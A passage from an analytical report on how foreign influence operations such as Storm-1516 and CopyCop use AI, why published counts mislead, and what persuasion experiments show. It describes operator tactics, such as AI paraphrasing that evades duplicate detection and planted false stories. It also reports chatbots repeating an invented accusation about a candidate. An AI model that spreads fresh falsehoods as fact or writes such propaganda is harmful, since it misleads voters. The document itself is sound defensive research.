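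Outsiders can't examine these documents, and the service that supplied them may have been selective. Dougan told the newspaper that they must be fabricated, that nobody paid him and that he wasn't behind the sites. His denial is less convincing because, according to Recorded Future (2024), he had said earlier that year that he owned several of the network's new domains. The US Treasury also said in December 2024 that the GRU had supported the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, but the Treasury may have relied on some of the same documents.

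VIGINUM tried to check the claim about Khoroshenky. It found the programme of an October 2022 conference in Moscow, which listed a man with his reported cover name as the think tank's deputy director, alongside Dougan. In leaked personal data, it then found a man with the officer's real surname and the same first name and patronymic, whose address was listed as GRU headquarters. These findings make the documents more credible, because the programme came out two years before the newspaper's article. But a forger could also have read the programme, and VIGINUM did not confirm Khoroshenky's role.

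The French Foreign Ministry was less cautious than VIGINUM. VIGINUM's heading describes Storm-1516 as "potentially" coordinated by a Russian intelligence service, while the ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) says that Russia created it. The ministry may have had intelligence that VIGINUM couldn't publish, but VIGINUM's public report doesn't support such a firm statement.

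The chats that appear to show messages from Sofia Zakharova, the Kremlin official, provide evidence about the later French sites. According to gnidaproject, she shared a report on the success of a false story that Armenia's prime minister owned a mansion in Marseille. Recorded Future found that story on infofrancaisedujour.fr, one of these sites, on 29 May 2025. If the chats are genuine, a Kremlin official was following the results of a story that the French network had carried. They don't show that she ordered the story or knew about the site.

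The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that Russia also gave Dougan a state medal in December 2025 for his "fight in the information war", the same month that the EU sanctioned him. The medal is evidence that Moscow encouraged his work, but it doesn't prove that Moscow directed it, since governments also reward people who acted on their own.

If the documents are authentic, the 2024 network counts as "state-ordered" on the spectrum of state responsibility. The public evidence supports at least moderate confidence that it was "state-coordinated". There is high confidence that the French sites of 2025 belonged to the same Russian network, and moderate confidence that the state coordinated it. It remains unclear which agency gave the orders and whether Dougan still ran the websites.

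## What published counts measure

The Storm-1516 study covered 84 websites from one operation. Broader claims about AI in influence operations usually rely on larger totals, such as 40 networks, 200 websites or half a million posts. These totals count different things, and most lack a denominator, the larger group you would divide a count by to get a rate.

| Figure | Unit | Who counted | Denominator | Left out |
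|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 40" since February 2024 | Networks that broke OpenAI's rules, including scammers and hackers | OpenAI | None | Networks it missed or didn't write about; users of other models |
| Nine | Operations chosen as case studies | Graphika | None | Operations without AI; operations nobody has exposed |
| More than 200 in 2025 | Websites of one operation, CopyCop | Graphika, drawing on Recorded Future | None | Sites nobody has linked to it |
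| 250,000 and 590,000 in 2024 | Refused requests for images of American politicians | OpenAI and Meta | None | Requests that succeeded; other image generators |
| Under 0.5 percent, then just over 1 percent, in 2024 | Election-related use | Anthropic | All use of its models | Influence work on other subjects |
| More than 500,000 in early 2025 | Messages that Taiwan considered suspect | Taiwan's National Security Bureau | None | Messages its monitoring missed |

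### OpenAI's networks and Graphika's case studies

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024. All of them had violated its usage policies, but many weren't influence operations. Of the seven case studies in that report, three are about hacking, one is about scams, one is about accounts linked to Chinese government bodies, and two are about influence operations. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, four of the seven case studies are about influence operations. If the 40 networks had the October mix, about 11 would be influence operations, and with the February mix, about 23 would be.

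The total also leaves out any network that OpenAI banned without publishing a report. OpenAI's earlier reports were mostly round-ups of unrelated cases, while those of June, August and October 2026 each covered one or two influence operations. The number of reports rose in 2026 and the number of cases per report fell, but neither trend is evidence of what operators were doing.

Networks also vary widely in size, but each adds one to a count of cases. A single account revealed China's "cyber special operations", and its user described an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The Bangladeshi operator whom Anthropic banned seems to have worked alone.

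Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* presents case studies of nine influence operations. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call them a "representative sample" of documented operations but don't explain how they chose them. The report's key findings list only seven, leaving out Shadow Play, a network of pro-China YouTube channels, and Sneer Review, an operation that OpenAI had exposed. Four of the nine are linked to Russia and four to China, and the other promotes India. None is Iranian, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported Iranian cases. All nine used AI because the report is about AI use, so they can't be used to estimate what share of influence operations use it.

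The sample probably favours careless operators too. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe the content as "often laughable" and write that researchers can easily spot signs of inauthenticity in the accounts and sites distributing it. Researchers would be less likely to document an operation that hid these signs. The finding that AI content is mostly poor may therefore apply only to exposed operations.

### Websites, refusals and election use

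CopyCop's "more than 200 websites" all belong to one operation. VIGINUM counted at least 293 sites that it had connected to the network by March 2025, including older ones, so adding the two figures could count some sites twice. Neither figure is the number online at any one time, because sites keep disappearing. A new site costs little when a program fills it with articles. Most of the American sites that Recorded Future examined had never carried a planted story.

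The number of refused image requests is even further from a count of operations. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of American politicians in the month before the 2024 election. The requests could have come from people who wanted a joke picture of a candidate, and someone who rephrased a refused request ten times would have added ten more to the total. Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests, which might mean that it had more users or a stricter filter, or that Meta used a broader definition. Both totals also leave out every image that an operator did manage to make.

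Anthropic's figure is the only one in the table with a denominator. The company reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of overall use in 2024, and just over 1 percent in the weeks before the American election. But the numerator is defined by topic rather than by abuse, so it would presumably include a student who asked how the electoral college works and might exclude an operator who had a model translate an article about Ukraine.

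Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite the figure as a sign that the industry had overstated the threat, but a small share is poor evidence of that. If a service handled 100 million conversations, 0.5 percent of them would be 500,000. A single operator needs only a few hundred to supply a network of fake accounts.

### Taiwan's half a million messages

In April 2025, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, told parliament that it had found more than half a million suspect messages that year. Some writers, including at least one specialist, now misread this as a count of AI-generated posts. Wang, who co-wrote an academic paper on AI propaganda, writes in *Generative Propaganda Explained* that the bureau had reportedly detected more than 500,000 "AI-generated or manipulated posts".

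The bureau counted all suspect messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Reuters' *Taiwan says China using generative AI to ramp up disinformation* (2025) draws on a copy of the bureau's report and calls them "controversial messages". The Taipei Times gives the total as 510,000, compared with 442,652 in the first quarter of 2024, and mentions China's growing use of AI separately. The confusion probably comes from headlines like Reuters', which emphasize AI.

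Later coverage is more ambiguous. In April 2026, the Taipei Times wrote that 860,000 disputed messages "were produced using generative artificial intelligence". Taken literally, this means all of them were AI-generated, including those that Chinese state media distributed. The bureau would have had to establish how each message was written, which is very hard for short posts. More likely, the article merged two statements. *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (Lee, 2026) reports that in October the bureau listed AI-generated videos as one tactic alongside content farms, fake accounts and floods of comments. Its total for the first nine months of 2026 was more than 2.5 million, up about 48 percent from 1.69 million a year earlier. SETN's *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警*, a report in Chinese on the same figures, uses the term 爭議訊息, or "disputed messages", which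 doesn't imply that the messages were AI-generated or, strictly speaking, false.

Many of the messages may not be false. In 2024, the bureau's director, Tsai Ming-yen, said that staff and automated systems record controversial content, such as a rumour that a vice-presidential candidate had a secret boyfriend. They had collected about 1.3 million posts since the previous year. The Taipei Times (2024) first reported that the bureau identified 20,000 to 30,000 false posts among them every month, but a day later it gave the same numbers for every week.

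The monthly rate is more plausible. Over a year, the weekly rate would produce 1.0 to 1.6 million false posts, which is most of the collection at the low end and more than all of it at the high end. The monthly rate would produce 240,000 to 360,000, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the collection. The monthly rate also fits better with Tsai's statement that the bureau passed on 5,000 to 6,000 posts a week after fact-checking. If the monthly rate is right, the bureau hadn't found most of the disputed posts to be false.

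Also, not every message comes from a coordinated network. *認知作戰及爭議訊息應處作為*, a Taiwanese Ministry of National Defense slide deck on cognitive warfare and disputed messages, breaks down the 2024 items by theme and gives a "coordinated share" for each, from 19 to 31 percent. Across the five themes, that comes to about 370,000 of 1.5 million items. The ministry's data may differ from the bureau's, and the percentages depend on how the ministry defines coordination. But real people clearly contribute to the discussion. Lee cites an investigation by Reuters and the Taiwanese research group IORG that found Chinese state media increasingly amplify Taiwanese influencers and politicians who criticise the ruling party.

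The annual figures also give different impressions of growth, depending on the unit:

| Year | Suspect messages | Suspect accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.329 million | 16,555 |
| 2024 | 2.159 million | 28,216 |
| 2025 | 2.314 million | 45,590 |

A January 2025 Taipei Times article reported that disinformation had doubled in 2024, but the number of messages rose by 62 percent. In 2025 the number of messages rose by only 7 percent, while the number of accounts rose by 62 percent. The bureau passed fewer cases to other agencies, about 3,200 in 2025 compared with 3,900 in 2024, according to that article and a later one (Taipei Times, 2026). The bureau's figures could therefore support a claim of slow growth, rapid growth or decline in 2025, depending on which count is cited.

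### Claims, campaigns and incidents

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models will write posts for state propaganda, draws its examples from "over 2,100 information operations". Each of these is much smaller than a campaign. It is a single claim that would be harmful if people believed and shared it, and software has merged the duplicates. The claims come from about a million items a week published by outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, including open state media and diplomats. An "information operation" could therefore come from an ambassador posting openly under his own name. The total also isn't a count of AI-generated claims, because the AI models come in only when the researchers test them.

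The same paper describes the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which can be counted as one network, about 150 domains or the more than 3.6 million articles it published in 2024.

AI can change a count without changing the number of posts. Wang points out that spammers used to copy and paste the same text, whereas a language model can paraphrase it endlessly. Software that merges identical posts would count a thousand copies as one message but might count a thousand paraphrases separately.

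Databases of AI incidents can reduce a large campaign to one entry. OECD's *China’s AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Taiwan* (2025) recorded the news about half a million messages aimed at Taiwan as a single "AI incident". One deepfake of a mayor could also count as an incident. The entry draws on press reports, so a count of such entries partly measures how much journalists write about AI.

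Investigators also have to decide where one campaign ends and another begins. Recorded Future exposed Operation Undercut in 2024 and tied it to the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger, but Graphika counts Undercut and Doppelganger as two operations. After OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw accounts on X use the same methods for pro-China, anti-China, pro-Russian and pro-Indian messages. They suspect a commercial firm with several clients. If they are right, counting by operator would give one operation, and counting by client would give at least three or four. Adding up different organisations' lists can also count the same operators twice, as with those whom both OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

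The label "AI-enabled" has no minimum amount of AI use. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to write posts, extract usernames and format data for worksheets. If they had used it only for the clerical tasks, a count of operations that used AI could still have included them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russians ran a fake research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, so the label “AI-enabled” is accurate, but a reader might take it to mean that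 most of the content was AI-generated.

### When detection improves

Every count of operations depends on how many exist and how many investigators find:

Reported operations = actual operations × share that investigators detect and report

Suppose 40 influence operations use AI every year, and investigators detect and report 10 percent of them, or 4 cases. The next year an AI company hires more investigators, and the share rises to 20 percent. The number of reported cases doubles to 8, even though the operators' use of AI hasn't changed.

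The error can also hide real growth. If the number of operations doubled to 80 while detection fell from 10 to 5 percent, investigators would still report 4. Detection could fall if operators moved from ChatGPT to open-weight models that they run themselves. OpenAI's total might then decline even as AI use increased.

Small counts also vary by chance. If there were 40 operations each year and investigators had a constant 10 percent chance of detecting each one, they would report 8 or more in about one out of every 24 years.

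Detection effort has changed a lot. By April 2025, Taiwan's bureau had set up an automated monitoring platform with companies and academics, according to the Taipei Times. Software like this finds messages that staff would have missed, so part of the increase since then may come from better searching. The bureau recorded a 664 percent rise in suspect messages on forums in 2024, compared with 40 percent on Facebook. Chinese operators may have moved to forums, or the bureau may have started to search them more thoroughly. In the United States, the government has closed offices that tracked foreign operations, which would tend to lower official counts regardless of what Russia and China did.

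### What the totals can support

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that an operator used AI, and there are now dozens. They involve operators linked to Russia, China and Iran, as well as private companies and individuals. Spamouflage, Doppelganger, CopyCop and Matryoshka have all used AI. The published cases support high confidence that AI use is common among known influence operations and isn't confined to one country or one company's models. With duplicates removed, the count of published cases is also a minimum for the number of operations that have used AI.

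The cases can't show what share of all influence operations use AI. OpenAI finds operations by looking at its own customers, so all of its cases involve AI. They can show growth only if the detection rate stayed constant or somebody measured how it changed. They are also weak evidence of effect, because a count of messages doesn't measure how many people read or believed them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

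### Data that would repair the counts

Platforms are in a good position to estimate how common AI use is because they remove networks whether or not the operators used AI. A platform could examine every network it removed in a year and publish the cases without AI along with the others. Suppose it found evidence of AI use in 18 of 30 networks, good evidence against it in 4, and couldn't tell in the remaining 8. Between 60 and 87 percent of the removed networks would have used AI. That range is wide, but it does estimate prevalence among the networks the platform caught. The platform should also record what AI did in each network, so that readers can distinguish a generated logo from a thousand generated articles.

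An AI company could measure its detection rate by having a separate team run mock operations without warning its investigators. If the investigators found 10 of 50, the company could estimate that it detects about 20 percent of real operations, provided the mock ones resembled them. Repeating the test every year would show whether a rise in reported cases came from better detection.

Two organisations could also compare their lists. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

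Estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

If one organisation found 12 operations, another found 10, and 3 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 ÷ 3, or 40. The formula assumes that the organisations search independently and that all operations are equally easy to find. But companies send each other tips, as Meta did with "No Bell". Tips increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. To use this method, the organisations would have to mark which cases began with a tip and agree on what counts as one operation.

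For Taiwan, a random sample would be more useful than a larger total. The bureau could draw 1,000 of its 2.5 million messages and have analysts check each for falsehood, coordination and AI use. If 300 were false, the estimate for the whole collection would be 30 percent, give or take about 3 points. AI use would be harder to establish, so the analysts would need an "unknown" category. To measure growth, the bureau would have to search the same platforms with the same software every year, or run its new software on an archive of old posts.

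## Whether AI makes influence operations more effective

An operation can become more effective by publishing more, spending less, reaching more people, changing more minds or getting more people to act. Progress on one of these doesn't guarantee progress on the others. The usual argument that AI strengthens influence operations joins them in a chain:

1. AI lets operators publish more for the same money.
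2. Publishing more reaches more people.
3. Some of those people change their minds.
4. Some of the people who change their minds act differently, for example by switching their vote or staying at home.

Each step depends on the one before, so the numbers multiply:

People who act differently = items published × readers per item × share persuaded × share of those who act

If an operation publishes 1,000 articles and each gets 50 different readers, it reaches 50,000 people. If 1 percent of them change their minds and a tenth of those act on it, the operation has changed the behaviour of 50 people. If AI raises the number of articles to 2,400 but the total audience stays the same, each article gets about 21 readers and the operation still changes the behaviour of 50 people.

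### Output and cost at DC Weekly

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site from the Russian network that analysts now call CopyCop. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues obtained a nearly complete record of the site's posts before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

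Until 20 September, DC Weekly copied other outlets' articles word for word and replaced the source's name with its own. Its main sources were RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. After that date the wording was new, but many stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles published elsewhere the same day. One of the first reworded stories carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions weren't necessarily those of Fox News. Others contained a model's score of the source story's importance, so the operators apparently used AI to choose stories as well as to rewrite them.

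After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline. A comparison with the slower months would have made the increase look even bigger.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their evidence for this is weaker. They used software to estimate the share of each article devoted to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares, which is higher when they are more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, although they call it almost a doubling. The average also measures the mix of topics within each article rather than the range across the site. A site that mixed the same three topics in every article would score higher than one with 28 articles, each entirely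 on a different topic, which would score zero.

A second test found that the focus changed between June and October. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39.

Wack and colleagues had no financial records, so they could only infer that AI saved money. An older operation gives some idea of the possible savings. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people in 2016 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. DC Weekly alone averaged about 660 articles a week over the eight months. This comparison makes DC Weekly look more efficient than it was, because the agency's staff made memes and ran fake personas, while DC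 Weekly took its articles from other people.

Using AI to write text saves only part of a campaign's budget. A user linked to Rybar, the Russian network behind the operation "Fish Food", used ChatGPT to work on proposals for interference campaigns in Africa. OpenAI reports that the most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The proposals included local agents, large events and paid articles in French-language media. If writing made up a fifth of that $600,000, a model that did all of it for free would still leave $480,000 a year in other costs.

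### What a before-and-after comparison can't exclude

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operation may have changed in other ways when it adopted AI. The summer slowdown would fit a relaunch in which the operators rebuilt the site and perhaps also got more staff, a better server or orders to publish more. Any effect of these changes would show up in a before-and-after comparison as an effect of AI.

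Copying an article takes less work than having a model rewrite it, so AI can't have raised DC Weekly's output by saving its staff the trouble of writing. It may have helped by selecting stories, translating Russian ones and adding a political slant to mainstream reports that lacked one. But an ordinary script could also have raised output by speeding up the copying.

The site also changed its sources, and after the switch it drew largely on Fox News and Russian state media. Stories taken from Fox News might include more about crime and guns even if a person copied them by hand. Hamas also attacked Israel on 7 October, 17 days after the switch, which changed the news everywhere. Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine and still found more about crime and guns after the switch, but that adjustment doesn't account for the new sources.

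The date when AI use began is somewhat uncertain. According to the Washington Post's documents, Dougan was using AI on an American site by mid-2023. If that site was DC Weekly, the switch to AI was less abrupt than Wack and colleagues assume. However, they traced every story before 20 September to a word-for-word original.

The study had no similar site that kept copying by hand through the autumn for comparison, so it can't establish how much of the 2.4 growth AI caused. AI was still probably useful to the operators. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, they quickly set up more fake American outlets that worked in the same way, and they are unlikely to have kept a method they thought had failed.

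### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often assess reach with the Breakout Scale, which ranks an operation by the kinds of places its content got to. Ben Nimmo devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020. He later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale in its reports.

| Category | How far the content spread | Examples from OpenAI's 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation's own accounts | "Tech and Tariffs" |
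| 2 | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (lower end), "Fish Food" (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" (both low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it | |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response or another concrete action, or includes a call for violence | |

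"Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" got the highest ratings because news outlets published their articles. Both did badly on social media. "Trolling Stone" Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post. One "No Bell" page had about 3,000 followers, while three newer ones had almost none. But OpenAI found the byline of Manuel Godsin, the invented scholar supposedly trained in Norway, on 53 articles online, many of them on African news sites.

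OpenAI couldn't confirm why the Argentine sites accepted the "Trolling Stone" articles. An editor may have needed copy, or someone may have paid to have them published. Either could equally explain why a site accepted an article written by a person. AI gave the operators usable Spanish at low cost, but the rating is not evidence that AI got the articles accepted.

The scale also doesn't measure how many people saw an operation's content or whether they believed it. An article on a small regional news site can put an operation in Category 4, while a tweet with 150,000 views may leave it in Category 3. The categories are ranks, so placing an operation in Category 4 doesn't mean it was twice as effective as one in Category 2.

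Follower numbers can mislead as well. In a case called "Vague Focus", which OpenAI put at the low end of Category 2, one X account had 17,000 followers. The account began under another name in 2014, tweeted for three days and then stayed silent until mid-2024. OpenAI noted that this pattern is typical of accounts that operators have taken over. If that happened here, the followers never chose to read the operation's posts.

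### Six tweets from one prompt

"Fish Food" is an unusually direct test of whether AI text attracts an audience by itself. OpenAI compared the view counts of the six tweets it had matched to a single prompt. The most viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, and the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. All six tweets came from the same model and the same prompt, so the use of AI can't explain why one did so much better than another. But the comparison doesn't show whether human-written tweets from those accounts would have had more or fewer views.

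Follower counts may not fully explain the difference in views either. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views. Better timing or a repost by another popular account could explain the rest.

Operators can also fake views. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of false posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. A contractor paid by the view has an obvious reason to do this. Researchers who trust public view counts would then overestimate the audience.

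The second premise of the argument, that more output brings more reach, is therefore the weakest. AI can write a thousand posts in an afternoon, but it can't give new accounts 600,000 real followers. An operation that already has an audience benefits much more. Rybar's main Telegram channel, for example, has about 1.4 million subscribers, so its posts have an audience whether a person or AI writes them.

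### The dispute over Storm-1516's reach

Investigators have drawn apparently opposite conclusions about how many people AI-assisted operations reach. In a Graphika study of nine operations, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that production had become faster and larger in scale, but quality and engagement from real audiences remained low. They write that CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, but in the same paragraph they report that VIGINUM, the French agency, judged the operation to have already achieved very high visibility.

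Graphika's and VIGINUM's findings can both be right because they measure different things. Graphika looked at how people responded to what the fake sites posted. VIGINUM assessed Storm-1516, which plants a small number of invented stories and has influencers and foreign media spread them, so a story can spread even if hardly anyone visits the site where it first appears.

Most of DC Weekly's thousands of articles were filler that made the site look like a newspaper, but more than a dozen were carefully made false stories, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. According to Wack and colleagues, tens of thousands of people on social media repeated the yacht story, as did members of the US Congress. The spread of that story alone would put the operation in Category 5, although an average over all the site's articles would have made it look like a failure.

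AI's contribution to that success is hard to estimate. The filler may have persuaded a few doubtful readers that the site was genuine, but many people who shared the yacht story probably never looked at the rest of it. Somebody still had to invent the story and get it to people with large followings.

Metrics can also conflict within one operation. The YouTube channels of Shadow Play, a pro-China network with AI-generated voiceovers, together had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy count it among the operations that failed to attract organic engagement. The network had made more than 4,500 videos by 2023, so they averaged at most about 27,000 views each, and some of those views may not have come from real people.

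After the 2024 elections, Meta reached a conclusion similar to Graphika's, saying that the impact of AI was "modest and limited in scope". Meta has better data on its own platforms than anyone else, but it also has an interest in the answer.

### Experiments on persuasion

The third premise, that readers change their minds, has the most experimental support. In an early study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took real articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write others supporting the same claims. About 24 percent of Americans who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with about 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and about 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

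The AI-generated articles were slightly less persuasive than the human-written ones, so the finding doesn't mean that AI makes propaganda more persuasive. It matters because propagandists can use AI to get nearly the same effect with far less work. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, fairly summarised the finding as a "yes" to whether foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda.

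Wack and colleagues ran a similar test with DC Weekly's articles. They showed a sample of Americans, balanced by age, gender and party, ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after. The analysis covered 880 people. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

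Readers rated the site's credibility almost identically in the two periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). This difference isn't statistically significant, which doesn't prove that credibility stayed the same, but the figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.05. AI is therefore unlikely to have changed the site's credibility much in either direction, at least for these 20 articles. With only ten articles from each period, one unusually good or bad article could shift the result.

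The earlier articles were copied from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit, so the test compared AI-rewritten articles with those outlets' work, not with what Russian propagandists would have written themselves.

Research on video shows a similar pattern. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a study at Utah Valley University in which real and synthetic videos changed viewers' opinions to about the same degree. An operation like Storm-1516, which has long used staged videos, can therefore replace a hired actor with a synthetic witness, but that wouldn't necessarily convince more people.

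AI may have a clearer advantage in repetition. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting one message from many accounts, but readers can notice the identical wording. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) tested messages that ChatGPT reworded for each post. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, the reworded posts increased participants' impression that many people believed the broader false story, while identical copies didn't. A team of writers could produce the same variety, but at much greater expense.

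Conversation may be more persuasive than any of these. In a Science article from December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and the more persuasive versions tended to make more false claims. Most known influence operations publish posts and articles rather than hold long conversations with readers, so the finding is mostly about what operators could do next.

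Many of these studies used models that are now old. GPT-3 wrote the articles in the 2024 experiment and, if the leaked notice is accurate, those on DC Weekly. Current models write much better, so the results probably understate what a capable operator could now produce.

### Paid readers and social feeds

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay every participant to read the article. Wack and colleagues also excluded eight people who finished the survey in less than 90 seconds. On a social feed, people scroll past most posts, and those who stop to read an article hostile to Ukraine often dislike Ukraine already.

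The effect measured in an experiment can be much smaller on a feed, where few people open an article and many of those who do may already agree with it. In the GPT-3 experiment, agreement rose by about 19 percentage points. Since 76 percent of people hadn't agreed to begin with, that is equivalent to persuading a quarter of them. Suppose 10,000 people see a link to the same article on a feed and 1 percent open it. If 70 of those 100 readers already agree, persuading a quarter of the other 30 adds seven or eight people, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point of everyone who saw the link.

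Participants also answered the questions right after reading, before they could forget the article or see anyone dispute it. On a feed, a correction or rival story may appear a minute later.

Forced exposure can also make propaganda look weaker than it is. An article from an unfamiliar website lacks the authority of a story shared by a friend, a favourite commentator or a senator. An experiment that shows each person one article also misses the effect of seeing the same claim every day for a month. Survey results could therefore overstate or understate the effect on votes, and estimating that effect requires separately measuring who sees the material, how often and from whom.

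### From opinions to actions

There is less evidence on the fourth premise than on the others. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election, and ten years later researchers still disagree about what difference they made. They are unlikely to find a clear answer for a campaign whose posts get a few dozen views.

An influence operation can change its targets' behaviour without persuading the public. The Chinese official whose reports on "cyber special operations" reached OpenAI described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether under harassment. One campaign against a pro-Taiwan X account supposedly used more than 50 fake accounts, along with terrorist images in private messages. The official suggested that some complaints to platforms included AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

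If these claims are true, the operations had serious effects on a small number of people that view counts would not measure. But the pro-Taiwan account and those of Hui Bo and Li Ying, the dissident known as "Teacher Li", were still active at the end of November 2025. AI's contribution is also uncertain here, since threats and false complaints worked before AI could generate fake screenshots.

A politician may also use a false story without believing it. Members of Congress who repeated the yacht story may already have opposed aid to Ukraine. Showing that the story changed a vote would require evidence that a member had intended to vote the other way.

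### The case for a growing effect

An operation with low average engagement can still be effective, because it needs only an occasional success. If each planted story has a 1 percent chance of breaking out, an operation that plants 20 stories has an 18 percent chance of at least one success, and one that plants 200 has an 87 percent chance. AI could therefore make an operation more effective by letting it plant more stories with the same resources, even if the typical story still fails.

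The calculation assumes that the two-hundredth story has the same chance as the first, but influencers may charge more or lose interest, and platforms may learn to recognise the style. The calculation is still the best reason to care about output even when most of it goes unread. It also fits with *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with people in Taiwan and India who make political content or defend against it. The interviews suggested that attention to deceptive deepfakes had overshadowed the more practical concern of efficiency gains.

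Axios notes that AI also lowers language barriers. This should help countries whose earlier propaganda failed abroad partly because it sounded foreign, but the benefit has been uneven so far. For example, the campaign against Sanae Takaichi used a stilted Japanese hashtag.

A worrying recent case is a fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. It appeared on X on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, and showed a supposed former student accusing Talarico of abuse. Shalev (2026), in the partisan newsletter article *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, reports that someone had set up the account in September with a real man's name and photograph. That man told a fact-checking site that the person in the video was "not me". Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it.

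The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, according to *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center. The article refers to these as people, but X counts views, and one person or bot can add several. X then suspended the account, but MPR News reported that copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

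Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. Gemini, Copilot and AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, all presented the invented story as real. The pages AI Overview cited didn't mention the accusation. Brandt argues that AI has become a way to distribute propaganda as well as produce it, and that a chatbot's answer has an authority that a post lacks.

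The mechanism is plausible. In the first hours after a false claim appears, nobody has published a rebuttal, so a chatbot that searches the web finds mostly the claim. Researchers call this lack of rebuttals a data void. Older search engines had the same weakness, and Brandt accepts that Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident.

The effect on voters is much less certain. NewsGuard's staff typed the questions, and no published figure shows how many Texans asked anything similar. Someone who asks a chatbot about the accusation has usually heard it already, so the answer does little to spread the story. But it could persuade a voter who had doubted the rumour, by seeming to confirm it.

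Other tests of chatbots have had mixed results. In June 2024, Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* reported that ten chatbots had repeated false stories from Dougan's sites in 32 percent of NewsGuard's tests. Decode39 describes a 2026 audit in which Claude repeated a false claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross a river into Hungary. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths at all the country's borders since February 2022.

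By contrast, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots mostly did well. NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them corrected the premise, as did AI Overview. The shelling was in June and NPR published its results at the end of August, so there was plenty of time for accurate reports to appear. The Talarico video had been online for less than a day. Chatbots may be fairly reliable about old falsehoods but unreliable about new ones, which would help an operator who spreads a new one during early voting.

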